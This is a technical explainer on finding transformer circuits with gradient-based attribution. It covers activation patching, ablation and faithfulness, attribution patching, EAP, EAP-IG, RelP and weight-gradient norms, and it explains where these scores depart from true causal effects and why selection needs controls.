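# Selection bias and controls in finding transformer circuits with gradient-based attribution

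## What a circuit claim is and why it needs controls

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes a text, split into words and word fragments called tokens, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Anyone with access to the model can look up its weights, but the weights alone do not show how the model arrives at an answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by tracing a behaviour to particular parts of the model and describing what those parts compute. They typically report a circuit, a small set of parts that they think produces one behaviour.

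Large models have too many parts to test one at a time. Many researchers therefore use gradients to score all the parts at once and keep the highest-scoring ones. They then need controls to tell whether those parts form a mechanism.

### The transformer as a graph

Each token enters the model as a vector, which is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The residual stream, a term from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

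Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions in the text by adding a weighted combination of the current and earlier tokens' streams to the current token's stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, so it has 144 heads in all. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream into one number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

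What a head in layer 2 adds to the residual stream is still there in layer 9 unless some component cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can use it directly. Heads within a layer are also independent of one another. The usual code multiplies all their outputs by one large matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this is equivalent to running each head alone and summing the results. It therefore makes sense to speak of removing a single head.

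The model's components form a graph in which each component is a node, with an edge to every later component that can take its output as input. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small. The researcher chooses how finely to divide the model, and this choice greatly affects the size of the search. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined models with 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 MLP neurons.

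*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines a circuit as the subgraph responsible for some behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines it operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. Responsibility is a causal claim that goes beyond measuring recovered performance, and most of the difficulty with circuits lies in getting from the measurement to the causal claim.

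### Two standard tasks

Wang and colleagues studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. In one example, the text is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the natural next word is "Mary". A simple rule finds this word by listing the names so far, dropping any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues attribute most of the model's behaviour on this task to 26 attention heads.

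They measure the behaviour with the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this type, GPT-2 small has a mean logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the right name 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes one name about 35 times as probable as the other. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda points out an advantage of this measure over plain probability. Some parts of the model only detect that a name comes next, and these should raise both logits about equally, so their contribution cancels. A fixed preference for one name does not cancel, so researchers remove GPT-2 small's built-in lean towards "John", which is about one logit, by averaging over sentences with the names swapped.

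The other recurring task is copying, or induction. When a text contains token A followed by B, and A later appears again, the model should continue with B. Conmy and colleagues give the example "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", which continues with "ley". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes a mechanism that uses two heads in sequence. A previous-token head in an earlier layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. When A appears again, an induction head in a later layer attends to the position whose record matches A, which is the position of B, and raises B's logit. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by this behaviour on arbitrary sequences. Test prompts are therefore often deliberately meaningless. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, strings together four random common words,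 a full stop and the first three words again, so that only copying can supply the fourth.

### Activation patching

To find out which components matter for the indirect object, a researcher compares the original sentence, called the clean prompt, with a corrupted prompt. The corrupted prompt is the same except that "Mary gave the bag to" replaces "John gave the bag to", so the correct answer becomes "John". Activation patching copies a component's activation (the numbers it produces) from the run on one prompt into the run on the other.

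In the version that Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe, there are three runs. The researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs the corrupted prompt, then runs the corrupted prompt again with one component's activation overwritten by its stored clean value. The effect of the patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted),

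where each word stands for the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" on that run. Suppose the clean run gives 3 and the corrupted run −3. If patching one head brings the corrupted run up to 0, the effect is 0.5, and the head has restored half of the behaviour.

One can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the first direction denoising. Denoising tests whether a component's activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. The two can give different results. If an output needs both head A and head B, noising either one breaks it, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does nothing because B is still corrupted. If either head is enough on its own, denoising either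 one restores the output, but noising one at a time misses both because the remaining head still produces it. Transformers contain structures of both kinds.

In denoising, patching a late component can also restore the answer when the relevant computation happened several layers earlier, because the component's clean activation already depends on the clean outputs of earlier layers. In the extreme case, patching the whole residual stream after the last layer restores the behaviour perfectly but gives no evidence about which components produced it.

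Patching also detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. Both sentences above call for a name, so the components that detect this have nearly the same activation in each, and swapping it changes little. A corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, none repeated, would also reveal the components that detect repetition. Any circuit found by patching is therefore specific to the contrast between the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploring and broad ones for confirming a hypothesis.

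### Ablation and faithfulness

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Since the model still has to run, something must stand in for what was there, and three substitutes are common:

- Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the component's average over a reference set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the component takes on another prompt, such as the corrupted one, which makes it the same operation as noising.

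Zero is an arbitrary replacement value. If later components depend on a component's average output as a constant offset, zeroing it does damage unrelated to the task. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zero ablation and switched to means. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling, arguing that zeros and means can both push the model into states that no real text produces.

Ablation can test whether a whole circuit is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives the removal of everything else. Faithfulness measures sufficiency by how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues measure it as the gap between the full model's mean logit difference and the circuit's. For their indirect-object circuit, the gap is 0.46 and the full model's mean logit difference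 is 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

Much of the later work uses a ratio instead. In the notation of Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, let Q be the change in the output measure when the input goes from corrupted to clean. Faithfulness is then

Q(circuit) / Q(full model),

with every edge outside the circuit held at its corrupted value. A score of 1 means that the circuit moves the output exactly as far as the whole model does. Scores above 1 are possible too, because the discarded part may contain components that push against the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads of that sort in GPT-2 small.

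### Why researchers turned to gradients

Exact patching needs a separate forward pass, one full run of the model, for every component and every pair of prompts. This is manageable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, but becomes difficult with larger models or when the model is divided into smaller components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculate in *AtP* that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each position.

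Attribution patching replaces all those runs with an estimate. It uses two forward passes and one backward pass, the step that computes gradients, to score every component. Nanda calculates the speed-up for GPT-2 XL, which is larger than GPT-2 small and has 1,200 heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much computation as four forward passes, which makes it 30,000 times faster.

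Gradient-based attribution scores are approximations. Nanda presented the method as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests, and Kramár and colleagues likewise use it as a filter, then run exact patching on the top-ranked components. This recheck catches components whose scores the approximation inflated, but it doesn't show whether the remaining components make up a mechanism.

### From a score to a mechanism

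A claim to have used gradients to find a circuit depends on five successive steps. For the indirect-object task, the steps might be as follows.

1. Score: a gradient calculation gives each of the 144 heads a number, an estimate of how far patching that head would move the logit difference.
2. Select: the researcher keeps the ten heads with the largest scores.
3. Ablate: the researcher removes the ten and sees the logit difference fall, or removes the other 134 and sees it hold up.
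4. Compare: the researcher sets this result against a reference, such as the effect of removing ten other heads.
5. Name a mechanism: the ten heads become "the indirect-object circuit", and each gets a role in it.

In Wu and colleagues' summary of ordinary practice, researchers evaluate all the components, select the most important, and consider the result responsible for the task. This is much the same procedure, but without the fourth step, the comparison. Huang counts its omission among the choices that researchers rarely audit.

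The comparison matters because the first three steps will produce a result for any model. Any list of 144 numbers has a top ten, even if the numbers are pure noise. The ablation in step three then measures nearly the same thing that the score in step one estimated, so the way the researcher picked the heads makes some drop likely. Some components also matter for every task. Zhang and Nanda note that the first MLP block of GPT-2 strongly influences the output regardless of the task. A search that includes MLP blocks is likely to rank it equally high for indirect objects and for arithmetic, and removing it will hurt performance on both. Huang orders the possible claims from weakest to strongest as correlation and decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution, and mechanistic role. A drop after ablation is an intervention effect, so it does not by itself establish either of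 the two stronger claims.

For any such circuit, we should therefore ask whether a set chosen in the same way, but with no mechanism behind it, would look just as good. If it would, the scores and the ablation are no evidence for the circuit, though it might still be real.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that appeared to respond, because it tested many spots without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis returns an explanation for a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It lists circuit discovery among the methods that have produced plausible explanations for networks with random weights. A standard statistical correction was enough for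 the original salmon, but the harder cases in neural networks involve effects that are large compared with chance and still typical of a randomised network.

A control supplies the missing comparison. The selected components can be compared with randomly drawn ones that match them in number and kind, or with the results of the same search on a network with random weights or on data without the effect. These controls test different things. For example, removing ten selected heads can hurt performance on the indirect-object task much more than removing ten random heads, yet do just as much damage to every other task the model performs.

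## How gradients score heads, neurons and edges

A circuit search first scores every component. In most gradient-based searches, the score estimates the effect of activation patching. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes a toolkit for circuit research whose stable algorithms include three such methods. All three approximate the model locally by a linear function whose slope is the gradient.

### Attribution patching

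Take one attention head in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. Let a_clean be the vector of 768 numbers that the head adds to the residual stream on the clean prompt, and a_corr the vector it adds on the corrupted prompt. Let m be the output measure, here the logit difference. If the prompt stays clean and only this head's output varies, m is a function of that output, m(a). The exact effect of patching the corrupted activation into the clean run is

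m(a_corr) − m(a_clean).

Attribution patching estimates the first term with a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its value and slope there:

m(a_corr) ≈ m(a_clean) + (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇m(a_clean).

Here ∇m(a_clean) is the gradient, a list of 768 partial derivatives. Each one gives the change in m per unit change in one entry of a. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves the attribution score:

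score = (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇m(a_clean).

For example, if the activation difference is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7, which predicts that patching would raise the logit difference by 0.7. The expansion leaves out second- and higher-order terms in the activation difference. These terms are zero if m is linear in a, but otherwise they can be large, especially when the two activations are far apart.

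A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives a_corr for every component, and a forward pass on the clean prompt gives a_clean. A backward pass from m on the clean prompt then gives all the gradients. One backward pass is enough because backpropagation works from the output towards the input, so it has to compute the gradient at layer 9 before the one at layer 2. To estimate denoising instead, a researcher takes the gradient on the corrupted prompt and reverses the difference to a_clean − a_corr. The two estimates can differ in size because the gradients on the two prompts need not be equal.

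With the definition above, a negative score means patching would lower the logit difference, so the head's clean output supports the right answer, while a positive score means it works against the right answer. Researchers handle the sign differently when they average over many prompt pairs. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair before averaging. Otherwise a head that scores 1 on half the pairs and -1 on the rest would average 0, the same as a head that does nothing. Averaging the signed scores is useful for finding heads that push in a consistent direction.

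### Scoring the connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the same estimate to edges in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Patching an edge from component u to component v changes only what v receives from u. For example, if a head in layer 2 feeds both an MLP block in layer 5 and a head in layer 9, a researcher can corrupt its contribution to the layer 9 head without changing its contribution to the MLP block.

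The input to v is the sum of the outputs of earlier components. Corrupting one edge therefore changes that input by z_u′ − z_u, where z_u is u's output on the clean prompt and z_u′ its output on the corrupted one. The EAP score multiplies this change by the gradient of m with respect to v's input:

score(u → v) = (z_u′ − z_u) · ∇m(input of v).

Scoring edges takes no more passes than scoring components. The researcher stores one output difference for each component and one gradient for each input, then takes the dot product for every connected pair, so three passes cover every edge in the model. An attention head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, so an earlier component can have three edges to the same head. The query and key together determine which positions the head attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them.

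A component's attribution score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. This follows from the chain rule, because a small change in u's output affects m only through the inputs that u feeds, including the direct connection to the logits. The gradient at u's output is therefore the sum of the gradients at those inputs. Edge scores of opposite sign can cancel, so a component with only two outgoing edges, scoring +2 and −2, has a score of 0.

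Backpropagation moves the gradient backwards through a component using that component's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives that gives the change in each output coordinate per unit change in each input coordinate. The EAP formula has no Jacobian between u's output and v's input because the residual stream adds one to the other, and the Jacobian of that step is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

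It does appear when both ends of the edge are activations with further computation between them. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, score an edge from an upstream activation u to a downstream activation d as

score(u → d) = ∇m(d) · J · (u_corr − u_clean),

where J is the Jacobian of d with respect to u. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. The last factor is the change in u, J converts it into a predicted change in d, and the gradient converts that into a predicted change in m. With single numbers in place of vectors, suppose that u changes by 2, that each unit of u moves d by 0.5, and that each unit of d moves m by 3. The score is 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3.

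Marks and colleagues treat every other node between u and d as a constant, so J contains only the direct influence of u on d. They compute ∇m(d), hold it fixed, take its dot product with d, and differentiate the result with respect to u. This gives ∇m(d) · J in two backward passes, whereas building J itself would take one for each coordinate of d.

A component has a separate activation at each token position in the prompt, and automatic methods commonly add up an edge's scores across positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, point out two problems with this. Scores of opposite sign cancel, so an edge that matters a great deal at two positions can end up with a total near zero. An edge with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position. They measured the effect of cancellation on the indirect-object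 task in GPT-2 small by ranking the edges twice, once with signed scores summed over positions and once with absolute scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data.

Their own version scores each position separately and adds edges between positions. The EAP formula does not cover these edges because it assumes that u and v are at the same position. To score each one, they recompute the head's output exactly with one query, key or value patched, then multiply the change in output by the gradient at the head's output.

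### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient taken at a single point can miss a component's effect completely or overstate it. Suppose the measure depends on one activation a as m(a) = min(a, 1), which rises until a = 1 and is flat after that. The clean activation is 2 and the corrupted activation is 0, so patching lowers the measure from 1 to 0, a true effect of −1. The gradient at the clean activation is 0, so the attribution score is (0 − 2) × 0 = 0. The gradient at the corrupted activation is 1, which gives a score of (0 − 2) × 1 = −2, twice the true effect.

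Averaging the slope over the whole interval gives the right answer. Divide the stretch from 0 to 2 into four equal parts and take the gradient at the midpoint of each:

| Value of a | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of min(a, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0.5, and (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1. This works because the average slope of a function over an interval, multiplied by the interval's length, is the function's total change. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used this fact in 2017 to score a network's inputs, in a method they called integrated gradients.

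Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They interpolate between the two prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that enter the model before the first layer. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the output difference z_u′ − z_u for every component.
2. Blend the two sets of embeddings in several proportions. With five steps, the blends are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean.
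3. Run the model forward and backward on each blend, and record the gradient at every component's input.
4. Average the recorded gradients, and take the dot product of the average with the difference from step 1.

The two indirect-object prompts differ in one name, so every blend has the same vectors except at that name's position, where it has a mixture of the vectors for "John" and "Mary". No word corresponds to the mixture, but the model can process it like any other vector.

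Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so in theory EAP-IG takes five times as long as EAP. They measure the gradient at the end of each fifth of the path rather than in the middle, which tilts the average somewhat toward the end of the path. If the activation in the example above moved in proportion to the blend, it would take the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradients would be 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score would be −0.8 instead of −1.

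Blending the embeddings changes every activation in the model at once, and a component deep in the network may not move in a straight line from its corrupted value to its clean one. The fact about average slopes therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate score for an individual edge. Marks and colleagues instead keep the prompt clean and interpolate the component's own activation, so the fact does hold. With enough steps, their version approaches the exact patching effect. It takes more compute, because changing an early component also changes the ones that depend on it, so they can't be interpolated in the same run. The compute grows with the number of steps, which is ten in their experiments, and with the depth of the model. Hanna and colleagues found that this slower version performed about as well as their own, which blends the embeddings.

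EAP-IG also works with output measures on which EAP fails. A common one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It applies to any task because the researcher does not have to name a right and a wrong answer. On the unpatched clean run, however, the two sets of probabilities are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of zero. Its gradient there is also zero, so EAP gives every edge a score of 0. EAP-IG avoids this problem because it uses gradients from the blended runs, which are non-zero.

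Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG scores had a correlation above 0.8 with activation patching scores, and that EAP's correlation was lower on every task. EAP-IG scores were not consistently closer in size to the true effects, though, so an individual score is not a substitute for a measured effect. EAP-IG also ordered the full list of edges no better than EAP did, but its top 50 or so edges agreed more closely with the top edges from patching. Agreement at the top is what matters for a circuit search, which keeps only the highest-scoring edges.

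### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference and replace the gradient. Their method, relevance patching, uses

score = (a_corr − a_clean) · ρ,

where ρ comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining a network's output. This technique starts with the output measure as a fixed total, called relevance, and distributes it backwards from layer to layer. Each activation receives a share in proportion to its contribution, and the rules aim to keep the total the same at every layer. The coefficient ρ is an activation's share of relevance per unit of activation.

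In practice, a researcher gets ρ from an ordinary backward pass by treating some parts of the model as constants:

- Normalisation layers divide a vector by a measure of its spread. RelP holds the divisor fixed.
- Many MLP neurons compute x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP holds Φ(x) fixed.
- Attention heads take a weighted sum of values. RelP holds the weights fixed, so no relevance flows back through the queries and keys.
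- Some MLP blocks multiply two signals together. RelP gives half the gradient to each.

The last rule prevents double counting. If two signals of 3 and 2 multiply to give 6, each signal times its own gradient is also 6, and the two shares add to 12. Halving each share restores the total of 6. None of these changes affects the forward pass, so the model's outputs stay the same. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

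Holding a factor fixed also gives the correct score in the min(a, 1) example when the corrupted activation is 0. At a = 2 the output is 1, which is 0.5 × a. With the 0.5 held constant, the slope is 0.5 and the score is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which matches the true effect. If the corrupted activation were 1, patching would change nothing, and the plain gradient would correctly give 0, but the fixed factor would give −0.5. RelP is therefore not always more accurate than the plain gradient, and finding out which is closer on a given model requires comparing both with real patching.

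Rezaei Jafari and colleagues made that comparison on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. RelP agreed with activation patching better than attribution patching did, most clearly for MLP outputs and the residual stream. The gap was largest for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Other fixes keep the gradient and correct its errors. They include AtP* by Kramár and colleagues, the second-order term in *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) and the calibration in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026).

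The choice between these scores makes a large difference to the circuit. Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP on the same six tasks and found a mean rank correlation of 0.36 between the two methods' scores for heads and MLP blocks. The resulting circuits for the same task had a Jaccard overlap of 0.23, meaning that 23% of the components that appeared in either circuit appeared in both. Since both scores are meant to estimate the effect of patching, at least one of them must often rank components inaccurately.

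### Features and neurons

The same product of a difference and a gradient works for units much smaller than a head. One such unit is a sparse feature, which researchers get by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, on the model's activations. The autoencoder rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of learned directions:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error.

Each v is a fixed direction, and each f is a number saying how strongly that feature is present. The vector b is a constant, and most of the f's are zero for any given x. Marks and colleagues treat every f as a component of the model, and they keep the error as a component too, so that the sum still equals x exactly. By the chain rule, the gradient of m with respect to f₁ is the dot product of ∇m(x) and v₁. The score of the first feature is therefore

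(f₁ on the corrupted prompt − f₁ on the clean prompt) × (∇m(x) · v₁).

Suppose the clean text is "The teacher", the corrupted text is "The teachers", and m is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A feature for singular nouns might have the value 4 on the clean text and 0 on the corrupted text, and each unit might lower m by 0.2. Its score is (0 − 4) × (−0.2) = 0.8, so patching it should shift the model towards "are". Marks and colleagues found that this score was accurate for most features but underestimated the effects of the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients in their experiments.

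Gradients can score neurons without a second network. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored individual MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activations, then uses a matrix to turn them into the vector it adds to the residual stream. Earlier studies had often scored the entries of that output vector and called them neurons. Arora and colleagues scored the activations instead, and their circuits were about 100 times smaller. How sparse a circuit looks therefore depends heavily on which unit the researcher scores. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP reduced the size further, to around 200 neurons for near-perfect faithfulness, and took one backward pass instead of ten.

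Both groups also score texts that have no corrupted partner, by replacing the corrupted activation with zero. The score then estimates the effect of zero ablation. Patching misses a component that has the same activation on both prompts of a pair, but such a component can score highly against a zero baseline, even if it is active on every text.

### The gradient of the weights

All the scores so far use the gradient with respect to an activation, or a substitute for that gradient. Researchers sometimes measure a component's importance by the norm of the gradient with respect to its weights instead. This norm is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Guo and Sheridan (2026) use it to shrink models in *Greedy-Gnorm*. They score each head by multiplying the norms for its query, key and value matrices, remove the lowest-scoring head, and then recompute all the scores before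 removing the next. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) calls a similar norm "gradient attribution" and draws conclusions from it about circuit discovery.

The weight-gradient norm, by contrast, shows how much the measure m would respond if someone changed a component's weights. That matters for training but is a poor guide to what the component does now. If a component multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W to give the output z = Wx, the norm of the gradient with respect to W at a single position equals the length of ∇m(z) times the length of x. The component's output is not one of these factors. For example, if the component has a single weight equal to 0, an input of 3 and a gradient of 2 at its output, the weight gradient is 3 × 2 = 6. Its output is still 0 on every prompt, so removing it would change nothing. Attribution patching gives it a score of 0, because its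 clean and corrupted outputs are the same. The weight-gradient norm is also never negative, and because it doesn't use a corrupted prompt, it cannot link a component to a particular contrast between prompts.

Ye compared the norm with ablation in small transformers, each with 16 heads and 4 MLP blocks, trained to reverse or sort lists of numbers. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting. Ye presents this as a failure of gradient-based attribution, but also notes that the norm measures sensitivity to changes in the parameters rather than direct contribution to the output. The result is a good reason to distrust weight-gradient norms, but not attribution patching or EAP, which Ye did not test.

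*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of score on the attention heads of GPT-2 small. On six tasks, ranking heads by the size (norm) of their weight gradients did about as well as ranking them at random, and EAP and EAP-IG did better. The norm discards the gradients' directions, which do contain useful information. The paper's proposed method looks for directions that the weight gradients share across different wordings of the same task, and it ranked heads about as well as the EAP methods without using corrupted prompts.

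Papers use "gradient attribution" for both estimates of patching and weight-gradient norms, so a reader has to check the formula to tell which one is meant. Only an estimate of patching contains a difference between two activations, or an activation minus zero.

| Score | What it estimates | Cost | Unit of analysis | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | Effect of patching one component, from the gradient on one prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all components | Head, MLP block, neuron or feature | Yes, unless the researcher takes absolute values |
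| EAP | Effect of patching one connection, from the gradient on one prompt | Same as attribution patching | Edge | Yes, unless the researcher takes absolute values |
| EAP-IG | Effect of patching one connection, from the average gradient over blends of two prompts | One backward pass per blend, often five | Edge; also used for components | Yes, unless the researcher takes absolute values |
| Integrated gradients on activations | Effect of patching one component, from the average gradient as its own activation changes | Grows with the number of steps, often ten, and with the depth of the model | Mostly features and neurons | Yes, unless the researcher takes absolute values |
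| RelP | Effect of patching one component, from a relevance coefficient | Same as attribution patching | Head, MLP block, neuron or feature | Yes, unless the researcher takes absolute values |
| Weight-gradient norm | Sensitivity of the loss or output to small changes in a component's weights | One forward and one backward pass, with no corrupted prompt | Weight matrix, or the matrices of one head | No |

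## Where gradient scores depart from causal effects

An attribution score is a linear estimate of the effect of patching one component, so it is inaccurate where the model is far from linear. Saturated attention, cancelling effects and large activation changes all cause such errors. Because of redundancy and self-repair, patching a component can also have almost no effect even though the behaviour depends on it. In that case, even a score that matches the patching effect exactly understates the component's role.

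### Saturated attention

An attention head scores each position by comparing the current token's query with that position's key. The softmax function turns these scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1. If only one key changes, the weight on its position follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s measures how well that position matches compared with the rest. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, where the weight is close to 0 or 1 and the attention is saturated.

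Suppose s is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of about 0.5. But the slope at s = 6 is about 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a drop of 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015, which is 3% of the actual drop.

Kramár and colleagues found errors of this kind in Pythia-12B, an open model. On a pair of prompts about cities and their countries, attribution patching ranked many queries and keys far below their true position, and patching many of these changed the attention weights substantially. They worried more about such false negatives than about false positives, because they recheck only the top-scoring components with exact patching.

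Their 2024 method, AtP*, adds two repairs to attribution patching. The first deals with saturation by computing the softmax exactly. For a query, it combines the corrupted query with the clean keys, computes the resulting attention weights, and multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient of the output measure with respect to them. In the example above, this calculation would start from the true drop of 0.5. Everything after the softmax is still a linear estimate. Repairing all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

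### Cancelling effects

The second repair is for components whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. A component affects the output directly through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly through later components that use its output. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by about 5%, the two parts sum to zero and the component drops out of the ranking.

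AtP* reduces the cancellation with a procedure called GradDrop. For each layer, it sets the gradient through that layer's output to zero and rescores every component. It then averages the absolute scores over the layers, scaled up slightly because dropping a component's own layer removes its direct effect. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one of them. Dropping that layer gives a score of 1.00, dropping any other gives 0, and the scaled average is 1/11, or 0.09. This overestimates the true effect of 0.05, but the component no longer scores 0.

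GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer. Cancellation also tends to depend on the particular prompts, so averaging absolute scores over many prompt pairs removes much of it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended the full AtP* only for single prompt pairs. For many pairs, they recommended the softmax repair alone for attention and plain attribution patching for neurons.

### A bound on what the search missed

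Neither repair guarantees that every important component scores highly, so Kramár and colleagues added a statistical check. It works as follows:

1. Set aside the top-scoring components, for example the first 1,024.
2. Patch random subsets of the remaining components, and record the effect of each subset.
3. For each component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. This estimates the component's own effect.
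4. Find the smallest effect size that the data can rule out for every remaining component, at a chosen level of confidence.

The result is a statement such as "with 99% confidence, no component outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than θ". The null hypothesis is that some component with a large effect has been missed, rather than the usual null of no effect, so too little data gives a loose bound instead of false reassurance.

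The check assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up. It also bounds only the effects of single components, so several of the remaining ones could still matter together.

### Curvature

Saturation is one case of a general difficulty. The gradient gives the slope of the output measure at one point, and the slope changes along the way to the corrupted activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies*, a June 2026 paper, writes the resulting error as

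error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Here δ is the change in the component's activation, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure with respect to that activation. The first term grows with the square of the size of δ, and the remainder grows roughly with the cube.

The paper's correction adds the first term to the attribution score. Writing out H would be impractical, but the formula needs only the product Hδ. A researcher can get this by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result. In practice the calculation takes a little under three times as long as attribution patching.

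The measure m(a) = a³ shows when adding a second-order term to the gradient estimate helps. If patching moves a from 1 to 0.8, the true effect is −0.488. The gradient estimate is −0.6, and the second-order term adds 0.12 to give −0.48. If patching moves a from 1 to −1, the true effect is −2. The gradient estimate is −6, and the second-order term adds 12 to give +6, which has the wrong sign and is twice as far from the true effect as the original estimate.

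Splitting a large change into K smaller steps, and recomputing the gradient and correction at each step, shrinks the bound on the error by a factor of K². Five steps bring the estimate in the second case to −1.68.

The paper tested both versions on attention heads. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
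|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |

In Pythia-410M the single step overshot, as in the cubic example. Factual recall is more worrying because the five-step correction removed less than a quarter of the error in all five models with a five-step result on this task. Integrated gradients should match exact patching with enough steps, but with ten steps it did about as well as the five-step correction in the three smaller models on which the paper ran it.

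The curvature that makes gradient scores inaccurate comes mostly from the rest of the network, so the shape of a neuron's own activation function predicts the error poorly. In the paper's experiments, the curvature of the whole network along the patch was 2 to 66 times larger than this local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Corrections based on local curvature produced errors above 750%. This helps to explain why AtP*, which recomputes only the attention softmax exactly, reduced the error less than the second-order correction did. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, AtP* reduced the typical error from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%.

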